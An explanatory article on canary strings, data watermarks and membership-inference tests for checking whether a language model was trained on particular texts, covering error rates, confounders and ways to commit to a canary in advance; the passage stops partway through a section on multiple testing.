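# Canary documents and related methods for verifying what an AI model was trained on

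## What is a canary document, and what can it test?

A canary document is a text in which someone has planted a secret, randomly chosen piece of content to find out later whether an AI developer trained a model on the text. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from trillions of words, and most developers describe this training data only in outline. A newspaper usually cannot search the data for its articles, but it can plant such content in them before publication and test the model for it afterwards.

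*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a news site might run the test. The site draws a random string, say vR8xJ4tG-603d, and hides it in an article's HTML, the code behind the page, where programs that collect web pages will pick it up but human readers won't see it. A year later, a company releases a new model. The site measures how probable the model makes that string and 999 others that it could have drawn but didn't, then ranks them all by probability. If the article played no part in training, the real string is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If it comes first, the site has evidence that the article was in the training data.

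The test depends on the string being random. Nobody else has a reason to write vR8xJ4tG-603d. An ordinary sentence from the article would make a poor test, because other sites may have quoted it or because any competent model would predict it anyway. Because the site chose the string at random, it can calculate the chance of a false alarm by counting the strings it could have drawn, without knowing how the company built its model. However, the owner has to plant the string before the text is collected for training. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) presents canaries to content owners as a complement to methods that start from a finished model and the disputed text.

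### What the test measures

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, the word "have" is a single token for the older model GPT-2. Swap in a lookalike letter from another alphabet and the word, unchanged to the eye, can break into three. (A random pattern of such swaps can itself serve as a mark.)

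At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. A token with a probability of 1 in 4 has a log-probability of about −1.4, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has about −4.6. The loss is the average log-probability over a text with the sign flipped, so a text of just those two tokens has a loss of 3.0. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it computes with, to lower the loss on the training text. A low loss can therefore be a sign that the model was trained on a text, but it is weak evidence on its own because text that is easy to predict also has a low loss. To account for this, the canary test compares the canary string's loss only with the losses of strings of the same kind.

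The idea came from privacy research. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) wanted to know whether a model trained on private messages might reveal a credit card number, and they borrowed the name from the canary in a coal mine. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news, trained a model on it, and scored all one billion nine-digit numbers that could have filled that position. The true number ranked first, and they reported that the model gave its sentence a probability of about 1 in 25,000, compared with about 1 in 390,000 for the runner-up, which differs by one digit.

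They then ran the test on Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on millions of users' messages. Canaries that were very rare in the training data had no measurable effect on the model. A canary they inserted 10,000 times became roughly a thousand times more likely than a random alternative, but was still far too unlikely for their methods to extract.

In that work the developer plants the canary and tests its own model. Privacy auditors still work this way, and according to *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) such tests also appear in developers' reports on their models. The same paper warns that recovering a canary may reveal little about how exposed the other training records are. This limitation matters less to a publisher, which wants to know whether its page was in the data, not how much of the data might leak. The publisher also differs from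 these testers in being an outsider who plants the canary, ideally without the developer knowing that it exists.

### From web page to chatbot

Several steps separate a published article from the finished chatbot, and each can weaken a mark. Developers first clean the text they have collected, which routinely includes deduplication, the removal of repeated text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists deduplication alongside filtering for quality and safety. If a publisher pastes an identical paragraph into 500 pages, deduplication may leave one copy.

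Pre-training comes next, in which the model learns to predict text using most of the data. The Allen Institute for AI pre-trained OLMo 2 1B, a small model, on 4 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 50 billion in a "mid-training" stage. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations, judgements about which of two answers is better, and rewards for correct solutions.

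In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured what a single document does to a model, which they could do because the institute had published OLMo's data and training recipe. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the mid-training data. Then they re-ran that stage and compared the result with the institute's own run, which included neither document. Among documents that were new to the model and added once, training raised the log-probability by an average of only 0.022 per token, which makes each token about 2% more probable. After the full post-training recipe, which turns the model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

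### How often a test is wrong

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Any such test can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the chance that the test flags a text the model was not trained on, so a test with a 1% rate wrongly flags one in every hundred such texts. Power is the chance that the test detects a text the model was trained on, so a test with 80% power misses one in five.

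The p-value of a single result is the chance of a result at least that extreme if the model had not been trained on the data. When the news site's string ranks third among 1,000 candidates, the p-value is 3 in 1,000, or 0.003. This is not the probability that the developer is innocent, because that also depends on everything else known about the case.

Researchers often summarize a test by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random training text above a random non-training text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. A test with a fairly high AUC can still miss most training documents when few false positives are allowed. The main test that Banaei and colleagues ran had an AUC of 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 3.8% of the documents that had been in training. It also used a second model trained on the same data without the inserted documents, which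 no outsider would have. Methods that used only the target model had AUCs within 0.07 of guessing.

When the same team pooled 13 matched pairs of documents and used the twin for comparison, its test had 80% power at a false positive rate of 5%. It is therefore far easier to test whether a developer used a newspaper's archive than whether it used one given article. But *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that rights holders often need a list of the suspicious documents to support a claim, and most existing methods for collections give only one result for the whole collection.

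### Canaries and two related methods

A canary is a discrete item, such as a string, a number or an invented phrase. Radioactive data is instead marked throughout with changes too slight for people to notice, and a model trained on it picks up a trace that statistical tests can detect. Sablayrolles and colleagues showed this in 2020 by making small random changes to images. In text, the owner can use a secret key to favour some words over others of similar meaning.

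Marks of this sort in training data help to show that a model learned from a text. They are easy to confuse with watermarks in a model's output, which help to show that the model wrote a text. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) explains one such watermark, a signal that Claude now embeds in much of the text it writes.

Owners who never marked their documents can use dataset inference, which pools weak evidence from many documents and compares them with a held-out set of similar texts known not to have been in training, such as unpublished drafts. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) found that pooling also helps with music and sound. Tests on single recordings were unreliable, but the pooled signal was statistically significant even for fairly small collections. The weak point is the held-out set, because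 drafts and finished articles differ in ways unrelated to training. A canary avoids this problem because its owner can generate as many equivalent strings as the comparison needs.

### Who is testing, and with what access

The news site in the example needed log-probabilities for the ranking described above, but many outsiders cannot get them. A person with chat-only access can only send prompts and infer from the answers whether the model has learned the string. Developers have a reason to withhold log-probabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that an evaluator can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

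Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute every log-probability, as often as needed, and may find an earlier version of the same model to compare it with. Banaei and colleagues found that an earlier published checkpoint worked as a substitute for the twin, but the test then needed 87 pairs instead of 13.

Researchers call these levels black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they use the terms inconsistently. Carlini and colleagues classify access to output probabilities as black-box, while Charnock and colleagues classify access to log-probabilities as grey-box. It is therefore safer to ask exactly what the tester can see than to rely on these labels.

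Access to the training data is separate from access to the model. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of data access: a yes-or-no answer on whether a given document is in the data, access to part of the data, and access to all of it. They found no current policy that requires even the yes-or-no answer. Outside evaluators have rarely if ever received training data, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

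A tester's access to a model depends a good deal on who the tester is. A rights holder typically starts with a chat window or a paid interface, but unlike other testers, it controls its own texts and can mark them before publishing them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the external regulator as its standard example of a black-box investigator, who sees inputs and outputs and needs the developer's cooperation for deeper access.

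A court's expert may get much more access. According to Shen and colleagues, a US district court in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* allowed data owners to inspect the developer's training data. An expert with that access could search the data for the canary, which is easy if the canary is a random string. Testing the model would still help check that the files provided are the ones the developer actually used. Academic researchers mostly work on open models or train their own, and nearly all the evidence on reliability comes from their work.

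### Three kinds of claim

Developers disclose some information about their training data. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, which EU law requires, is a few pages long and contains three kinds of claim. The first is "we used X". For example, OpenAI says the training data include text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The second is "we did not use Y". OpenAI ticked "no" when asked whether data from users' interactions with the model itself went into training, but added that it may use conversations from products such as ChatGPT and Codex. The third is "this summary covers our main sources". The summary lists these sources by category, including patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", without naming any websites.

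A canary can support the first claim. If a mark that exists only in X turns up in the model, at least some of X was in the training data, though one mark cannot show how much.

A canary can refute the second claim. Finding even one well-documented canary from Y in the model is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that it was trained on Y. Failing to find one only weakly supports the denial, because marks are often lost between the source data and the trained model.

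A canary helps least with the third. A canary from an unlisted site can show that the site's text was used, but not that the site was important enough to belong on the list. No number of canaries can show that a list is complete, because each one only tests for a source that somebody thought to mark in advance. Shen and colleagues say it is very hard to verify that a developer has reported everything unless the tester knows which texts to test for.

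The claims also have to be specific enough to test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the template for these summaries calls for a list of the top 10% of scraped domains, which would tell a site owner whether the developer admits to using the site. Another of OpenAI's categories, "Community and general-interest sites", is too broad to show this. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, has found 80 published summaries and 46 more models that appear to need one but have none. It gives the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

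## Why is it not enough that a model seems to know a text?

Most of the writing that rights holders worry about went online without a canary. An author who suspects that a developer trained on such a text can still measure the probability the model assigns to it, as ordinary membership inference does. This score is easy to compute but much harder to interpret, because a model can assign a text a high probability for many reasons besides having trained on it.

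### Scoring an unmarked text

The simplest score is the loss, and the tester flags any text whose loss falls below a chosen threshold. To allow for text that is easy to predict anyway, the tester can subtract the same text's loss under a second model, the reference model. Suppose a legal disclaimer has a loss of 1.2 under the suspect model and 1.3 under the reference model, while a poem has losses of 3.0 and 3.6. On loss alone, the disclaimer looks more like training text. After the subtraction, the disclaimer scores −0.1 and the poem −0.6, so the poem looks more like training text. Ideally, the reference model learned from similar text but none of the same documents, which is hard to arrange when every developer collects from the same web.

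Another score, Min-K%, averages the negative log-probability over only the least likely k% of tokens, so with k at 20, a 200-token passage is scored on 40 of them. The idea is that an unfamiliar passage usually contains a few tokens with very low probabilities, and that training on the passage raises them. A third score divides the loss by the text's compressed size, since repetitive text compresses well and is also easy to predict. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested all of these in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, along with a score that compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself.

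### The missing model

Suppose an article has a loss of 2.1, below the tester's threshold of 2.3. To treat this as evidence, the tester needs to know how often the article's loss would fall below 2.3 if the developer had left it out of training. Zhang and colleagues define this rate with an imaginary coin toss. The developer collects the article with the rest of the data, tosses a coin just before training, and deletes the article if the coin lands tails. The false positive rate is the chance that a model trained after tails would still give the article a loss below 2.3.

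To measure the false positive rate, someone would have to retrain the model without the article many times, because training is partly random. Outsiders have neither the rest of the data nor the full training procedure, and even one training run of a large model would cost too much. Instead, researchers usually count how often the test flags other texts that were certainly not in the existing model's training data. But this varies the text and keeps the model fixed, while measuring the false positive rate requires the opposite.

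Zhang and colleagues construct a case where the false-alarm rate on other texts is a poor guide to the rate for the article. Half of all models trained without the article happen to give it a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 1, while every other unseen text gets a loss of 1. With the threshold at 0.5, a tester could check thousands of other texts without a false alarm, yet an innocent developer would still face a 50% chance of a false accusation over this article. The case is artificial, and other texts might be a reasonable guide if they resembled the article, but such texts are hard to find in practice.

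### Comparing with later articles

Developers often publish a cutoff date, the date of their most recent training data. The model should not have seen anything published later, so a newspaper could compare the model's loss on its older articles with the loss on its newer ones. However, newer articles mention new people and events, and that alone may raise the model's loss on them.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that this had misled researchers. Many had evaluated their tests on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and pages about events from 2023 onwards. The best published test caught 43.2% of the older pages at a false positive rate of 5%. Without querying a model, a rule that flagged pages whose dates all fell before 2023 caught 52.3%, and a simple classifier based only on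 which words occur caught 94.7%. Das and colleagues examined eight such collections, and on each one a method that didn't query the model beat the best published result. High scores on these collections were therefore not evidence that a test could detect whether a model had been trained on a text.

Duan and colleagues measured the effect of dates using Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They took their unseen texts from a part of the same dataset that its creators had set aside. On Wikipedia passages, the reference-model score had an AUC of 0.579 for the largest model, which has 12 billion weights. They then changed only the unseen passages, replacing them with Wikipedia articles from August 2023 onwards, more than three years newer than the training text, and the AUC rose to 0.796.

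With fair comparison texts, none of the five scores got above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. One possible reason is that developers usually go through their pre-training data about once, so a single document has little effect. Another is that unseen text is rarely new from start to finish. About a third of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia passages also occurred in the training data.

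### Articles from around the cutoff date

Zhang and colleagues accept that comparing articles from just before the cutoff with articles from just after it can reduce the date difference, but they point out that this excludes most of a newspaper's archive. The official cutoff may also be inaccurate, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its data may include some later material.

A more serious problem is that developers may collect different sources at different times. If a developer last scraped a newspaper in 2022 but gives April 2023 as its cutoff, the data contains none of the newspaper's articles from early 2023. The test would then be negative even though the developer used years of older articles. Those older articles would also have been better targets, because other sites have had longer to copy them.

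Even papers posted only a month apart can differ in recognizable ways. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, and Das and colleagues found that research papers posted that month were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting command from one conference's template as those posted in February. When researchers compared papers from these two months, their best test caught 2.5% of the training papers at a false positive rate of 1%, while a word-based rule that used no model caught 2.7%.

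### How well the tests work on a fair comparison

Newer methods have improved on this only modestly. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, matched training texts and unseen texts on wording, and on date and quality where they could. They checked that a classifier given only the text could not tell the two groups apart better than chance. Of the 18 methods they tried, two tied for the best average AUC, 0.68, and one of those was the old compression score. The better methods reached about 0.9 on two sets of purpose-built maths problems, but only 0.62 on ordinary web pages, which are closer to what a publisher would want to test.

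When Shi and colleagues replaced the matched training texts with randomly chosen ones, some AUCs rose and others fell, by as much as 0.42. On one collection of web pages about mathematics, the AUC rose by 0.29 for the plain loss and fell by 0.31 for the compression score. A tester with a poor comparison set therefore cannot correct the result by discounting it, because the tester does not know whether it is too high or too low.

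Those tests take little compute. A much stronger one is available to testers with the resources to train many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of documents. About half of these models are trained on any given document, which gives the tester a comparison that outsiders lack. The test checks whether the suspect model's loss on the document looks more like the losses of the models trained on it or of those that weren't. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried this at scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights.

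The results were still weak. With 128 reference models and ordinary training, in which the model sees each document once, the highest AUC was 0.699, and the largest model's was only 0.553. The test worked better on a model that made ten passes over its data, reaching an AUC of 0.797. For one model trained in the ordinary way, 287 of the 1,000 documents that the test rated most likely to be training data had not been in the training set. A random selection of 1,000 documents from the pool would have included about 500 that were not in the training set.

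These models are much smaller than current commercial ones, and larger models may be easier to test. Shi and colleagues found that scores improved between 1 billion and 13 billion weights but levelled off at 32 billion. Banaei and colleagues judged the error rates too high to accuse a developer over most single documents.

### Harry Potter and Leo Osborne

Comparing an article with its own unpublished drafts avoids the date problem, but drafts differ from finished text in other ways. Zhang and colleagues raise another objection, which would apply even if the author had chosen between the versions at random.

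Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name from a hat, and "Leo Osborne" was as likely to come out as "Harry Potter". In the UK, the two first names are about equally common, and so are the two surnames. A developer removes every excerpt of the books from its data and trains a model only on openly licensed text such as Wikipedia. A tester takes a page from the first book, makes a copy with "Leo Osborne" in place of "Harry Potter", and measures the model's loss on both. The real page will very probably have the lower loss, because Wikipedia contains a lot about Harry Potter and nothing about a boy wizard called Leo Osborne. If the hat held 1,000 names and the tester compared them all, the real one might well have the lowest loss, for an apparent p-value of 0.001. The tester would wrongly conclude that the developer had trained on the books.

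The draw was fair, but its outcome affected what other people later wrote, including text that the developer did use. For a valid comparison, the tester would have to replace Harry Potter with Leo Osborne in every review, fan story and encyclopedia entry, train a new model on the changed text, and do the same for every other name in the hat. A random string that readers never see avoids this problem because it can't affect what they write.

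The example also weakens a kind of evidence used in lawsuits. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books, but a model could do that after learning only from the books' Wikipedia pages.

News agencies create a similar problem by selling one story to many papers. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 200 news articles that had near-copies and gave a Pythia model further training many times, varying whether the data included the article itself and whether it included the copies. They set the test's threshold for a 1% false positive rate, using models that had seen neither. When the data included near-copies but not the article, the test flagged the article 99.7% of the time. A newspaper could therefore accuse a developer of taking a story that the developer had licensed from another outlet.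 When the near-copies were replaced by paraphrases that shared few words with the article, the test wrongly flagged only 10% of articles, at a nominal rate of 5%.

Near-copies probably matter less in pre-training, where each text has less influence. When Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the words in Pythia's training passages with similar ones, the tests flagged the altered passages less often than ordinary unseen text. But swapping words can make a passage less natural and so raise its loss, which means this experiment doesn't reliably show what effect a syndicated copy would have.

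Fame is a confounder even when the training data are open to inspection. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted how often individual sentences occurred in the training data of two open model families. For sentences from the middle of well-known novels, detection by loss had an AUC of about 0.6, which was no higher for sentences with hundreds of copies than for those with fewer than ten. For 12 famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, the AUC reached 0.83. But those lines are common in both datasets because people quote them widely, so the result cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of fame.

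Nik Khah also changed one word in each sentence to a near-synonym. In over 90% of pairs, the author's original had the lower loss, and the margin was about the same whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times. So a model can give an author's exact wording a higher probability than a close paraphrase without having memorized it.

### The O'Reilly books

That finding is relevant to *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025), which tested OpenAI's models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher founded by co-author Tim O'Reilly. The publisher offers the start of every chapter, and all of chapters one and four, as a free preview and keeps the rest behind a paywall. This let the team look for signs that OpenAI had trained on the paywalled text.

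Their method, DE-COP, is a multiple-choice quiz. The model receives a paragraph from a book along with three paraphrases by another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and has to pick the original. The quiz presents each paragraph in all 24 possible orders, so a habit of answering "A" doesn't help, and pure guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers averaged the results for each book and calculated an AUC, which here is the chance that a book from before the model's cutoff scores above a book from after it. They gave these values, with 95% confidence intervals:

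| Model | Paywalled text | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) | 0.64 (0.36–0.93) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) | 0.55 (0.20–0.84) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) | 0.64 (0.39–0.86) |

Rosenblat and colleagues conclude that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4o on paywalled O'Reilly books. They suggest LibGen, a pirate library that had all of the books, as a possible source.

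The design compares older books with newer ones, so the objection about dates applies. The team used GPT-4o Mini to check for this. It has the same cutoff as GPT-4o, so if the newer books simply differed in style or subject, its scores should reflect that too. The check is sensible, but Mini's interval for paywalled text extends to 0.83, which is above GPT-4o's estimate. The researchers also warn that Mini may be worse at remembering text because it is a smaller model. It could also be worse at detecting differences between older and newer books, so its low score might not rule them out.

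The two groups of books are also far apart in time. To avoid doubtful cases, the team left out everything from the year of the cutoff, so the GPT-4o result compares 19 books from 2020 to 2022 with five from 2024. With so few newer books, one or two unusual ones could change the result substantially. The team does not report a blind classifier like the one Das and colleagues built, which would have shown how easily the two groups can be told apart by their words alone. Das and colleagues expected to find the date problem in the book collection that DE-COP's inventors had used to test it.

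GPT-4o picked the original paragraph 78% of the time even for books published after its cutoff, compared with 31% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it could evidently do well on the quiz without having seen the book. Comparing the same model's scores on older and newer books accounts for this, but the difference becomes harder to detect as models improve. Rosenblat and colleagues think it could become undetectable once the success rate on unseen books passes 96%.

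The gap between paywalled and free text is also uncertain, since the two intervals for GPT-4o overlap across most of their range. The researchers call their main finding preliminary. They also say that paywalled passages could have entered the training data more innocently, through users who pasted them into their questions to OpenAI's models.

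## How does a random canary give a known error rate?

To test an unmarked text, the tester has to estimate how the model would have scored it if the developer had left it out of training. A canary's owner can avoid making this estimate because they picked the canary at random, so the odds of the draw determine the chance of a false alarm for any model.

### The rank test

The news site in the earlier example drew one of N = 1,000 equally likely strings, hid it in an article, and later ranked all of them by the model's loss. Suppose it had decided in advance to accuse the developer if the published string was among the k strings with the lowest loss, say k = 10.

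Zhang and colleagues prove that the false positive rate of this test is at most k/N, here 1%. Take any model that the published string did not affect. Its 1,000 losses would have been the same if the site had drawn a different string. At most 10 strings can rank in the top 10, and the site made its draw without regard to the losses, so the chance that it drew one of those 10 is at most 10 in 1,000. The same limit applies to every model the developer might have trained without the string, so it also applies to the average over all of them. (The limit is "at most" because of ties. If the site gives tied strings the worse rank, fewer than 10 may qualify.)

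This is why nobody has to retrain the model. The only randomness that matters is in the draw, and the site controls that.

The test still works in the contrived case from the previous section, in which half of all models happen to give a text a perfect score without having trained on it. Suppose one of the 1,000 strings is like this. The site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing that string, and if it does, it has about a 50% chance of accusing an innocent developer. If it draws any other string, the unusual one takes up one of the top 10 places half the time, which slightly lowers the risk of a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues add up the cases and get a false-alarm rate of exactly k/N.

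The 1% therefore applies to the whole procedure, including the draw, and not to each string separately. It also does not measure the test's power, which is its chance of detecting training that did happen. A developer may well have trained on the article even if the model ranks the canary 400th.

### From ranks to p-values

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news site could give each article a random nine-digit identifier. That makes a billion candidates, far too many to score on a large model. Instead, the tester can draw M fresh alternatives from the same billion and count how many have a loss at least as low as the canary's. If that number is b, the p-value is

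p = (1 + b) / (1 + M).

The same random process generated the canary and the M alternatives. If the model has learned nothing about the canary, the canary is equally likely to land in any of the M + 1 places in the ranking, so the probability that b or fewer alternatives rank ahead of it is (b + 1)/(M + 1). If none of 9,999 alternatives does at least as well as the canary, p is 1/10,000, or 0.0001. If 24 of them do, p is 25/10,000, or 0.0025.

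The p-value is (b + 1)/(M + 1), where the added 1 includes the real canary in the count. Using b/M, the plain fraction of alternatives that did at least as well, can let a canary pass by chance more often than the threshold allows. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found this mistake often in genetics research. Suppose a tester draws 20 alternatives and sets the threshold at 5%. With b/M, the canary passes if b is 0 or 1, which happens by chance 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. When b is 0, b/M also gives a p-value of zero, although a model that never saw the canary will still rank it first 1 time in 21 on average. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the formal assumptions and proof behind the correct formula.

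With M alternatives, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), so a very small one requires many alternatives. Scoring more of them takes more queries but doesn't make the canary easier to detect. The number of possible canaries also limits how small the p-value can be. A three-digit canary can't give one below 0.001, because there are only 1,000 strings to compare.

### Marking a whole collection

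Wei and colleagues apply the same test to a collection of documents. The owner draws a secret random number, called a seed. A program generates a mark from the seed and adds that mark to every document before publication. To build the comparison, the tester gives the program other random seeds and scores the marks it would have added.

If the mark is a random string, the program appends the same string to every document, and the score is the model's average loss on the string alone. If the mark is a pattern of lookalike letters, the simplest version uses the seed to decide, for each of 28 letters, whether to swap it throughout the collection, which gives about 268 million possible patterns. The score is then the average loss over the last 512 tokens of the marked text, so the tester has to recreate that text under each alternative pattern.

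The owner draws the mark at random only once, however many documents carry it, so the test gives one p-value for the whole collection. Marking more documents makes the model more likely to learn the mark but does not raise the false positive rate.

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the real mark often had a lower loss than every alternative they sampled. The p-value is then the same whether the real mark's loss is slightly lower or much lower, so they also report a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the real mark's loss and the average loss of the alternatives. If the alternatives average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a real mark with a loss of 4.6 has a Z-score of −4. Wei and colleagues equate a Z-score of −2 with a p-value of about 0.05 and consider −4 extreme enough for most uses that involve many tests.

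These conversions assume that the alternatives' losses follow a bell curve. Wei and colleagues plotted the losses and found that they roughly did, with minor deviations for the simplest letter-swapping mark. But a plot of a limited sample is weak evidence about events with a chance of 1 in 100,000. The ranking doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is the safer basis for an accusation. Wei and colleagues calculate their p-values as the plain fraction, but this is easy to correct.

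An owner can also make a separate draw for each document and pool the results. *RepoMark* (2025) does this for computer code. It creates several versions of each file with different variable names, publishes one at random, and later adds up the ranks of the published versions. Suppose a project has 50 files with 10 versions each. If the model wasn't trained on them, the average rank should be about 5.5 and the total about 275, with a standard deviation of about 20. An average of 4.5 or lower (a total of at most 225) would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. A single file couldn't provide such strong evidence, because its published version would rank first out of 10 by chance 10% of the time.

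### How the guarantee can fail

The proof holds only if the published string is drawn at random. An editor who rejects a few strings for looking odd before publishing one has probably chosen a string to which a language model would assign a higher probability even without training on it. The same problem arises if the tester generates the alternatives differently, for instance by using capitals when the published string had none.

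Small differences between the items being compared can cause many false alarms. *CleanScore* (2026) tests whether a model has an unfair advantage on published exam questions by comparing its answers with those to fresh versions. In one simulation, the model had no such advantage, but the fresh versions were slightly harder. A test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% then raised a false alarm in more than two-thirds of audits, because the test is mathematically exact only when the two sets of questions are equally hard.

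*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026), the canary scheme for content owners mentioned at the start, compares canaries with "matched controls" chosen to resemble them. This is weaker than comparing them with other strings from the same lottery, because the error rate is only as reliable as the match. Weinberg's experiments can't show how good the match would be in practice, since they simulate the scores of trained and untrained models instead of measuring real ones.

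The proof also requires that the published canary not affect anything else in the training data. The Harry Potter example broke this condition, since other people wrote about the name that Rowling had hypothetically drawn. Some canaries meant for real use could break it too. One of Weinberg's is a plausible claim that a community regards "lattice-based attribution" as the gold standard. A reader might believe this and repeat it elsewhere, and a developer could then collect the repeated claim without collecting the original page.

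A meaningless string in a page's hidden code is much less likely to spread, but its owner can still leak it. If the owner pastes the canary into a chatbot and its developer trains on conversations, a later model may recognize the string without having trained on the article. Printing the canary in a public legal complaint could have the same effect. An owner who expects to test several generations of models should therefore plant several independent canaries and reveal them one at a time.

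### Committing to the secret in advance

Anyone who can choose the "canary" after seeing the model's scores can always get a significant result. A dishonest site could generate 10,000 random strings, score them on a finished model, and add the one with the lowest loss to an old article. It could then claim to have drawn that string years earlier and report a p-value of 0.0001.

*MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a similar trick with marks meant to show who built a model. On a model that carried no mark, a secret key drawn at random matched 13 of the 32 bits checked, short of the 22 required, but a key chosen after inspecting the model matched all 32.

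Someone accused by a data owner of training on marked data can also respond by forging a rival mark. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) reports that, across six marking methods, forged marks gave statistical evidence at least as strong as the originals. It also notes that existing schemes rely on an unstated assumption that the real owner can prove its mark came first.

The usual remedy is a timestamped hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. Before publishing the article, the site writes the canary into a file, computes the file's hash, and has an independent service record the hash and the date. In a later dispute, the site hands over the file, and anyone can check that its hash matches the recorded one. *DAWN* (2019), an early scheme for tracing copied models, has owners post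 hashes of their marks on a public bulletin board. Weinberg's alternative, sealing the canaries in escrow, requires trusting whoever keeps them.

The hash must not reveal the canary. If the file contained only a nine-digit number, a developer could hash all one billion possibilities, find the match, and delete the canary from its data. Adding a long random value to the file prevents this.

The file should also contain the rules of the test. Otherwise, the site could measure the loss in several ways and report only the one that gave a positive result. Li and Shen (2025), in *Robust and Hard-to-Remove GNN Watermarking via Topological Invariant Perception*, mark graph neural networks using a secret key, a method of reading the mark and a decision threshold that are all fixed in advance. They warn that searching over keys, model versions or thresholds after seeing the suspect model requires a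 further statistical correction. For a canary, the rules would include how to generate the alternatives, how many to use, what text to place before each string, and what p-value counts as a positive result.

An archived copy of the page can also show that the string existed before the model did. But it can't show how the site chose the string, or how many other strings the site published and could have presented instead.

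### Proving that the draw was random

A timestamp only shows when the site fixed its secret. A dishonest site could choose a string that almost any model can easily predict, such as 123456789, timestamp it, and later compare it with truly random numbers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that this kind of cheating works when people accuse others of copying their models. They prepared misleading test images in advance to fool models they had never seen. Even under rules that required timestamped evidence, their false claims succeeded against every scheme they tested. One of these claims targeted the model behind an Amazon image recognition service.

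One solution is to use a public source of randomness for the draw. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes such a procedure for companies that want to show auditors a fair sample of private data. The company first registers hashes of all its items. A randomness beacon, a network of computers that jointly publish an unpredictable number every three seconds, then determines which items the company must reveal.

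A publisher could adapt this to canaries by registering a hashed list of 10,000 candidates and letting the beacon pick the one to publish. Outsiders would see the beacon's number but not the list, so the canary would stay secret. It wouldn't matter if the publisher had slipped in an easy string, because the beacon would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it. The proof of the rank test doesn't require the candidates to resemble each other. However, the tester would have to rank the canary against the registered list, since fresh alternatives might be harder than the strings on it.

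The publisher could still cheat by registering many lists and showing only the most successful canary. Someone who tests 100 independent canaries on an innocent model has a 63% chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.01 or less. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the same effect in their own application, where a company holds 1,000 items, 10 of them bad, and must reveal a tenth of them. The company has a 35% chance of hiding all the bad items with one draw and an 88% chance if it secretly makes five draws.

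To prevent this, the auditor and the company agree on a name for the audit, and each registration server accepts only one list under that name. Afterwards, the auditor checks directly with the servers which list they registered, so the company can't hide a draw it dislikes and use another. Backdating a list would require every server the auditor relies on to collude. This protection covers only the agreed name, so a company can still keep drawing new lists if it can keep inventing identities and finds an auditor willing to accept any of them.

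### Fifty sites and twenty models

Honest testers can also get false alarms by running many tests. Suppose 50 sites each plant a canary and a researcher tests every canary on 20 models, for a total of 1,000 tests. Even if no developer used any of the sites, a threshold of 1% will produce about 10 false alarms.

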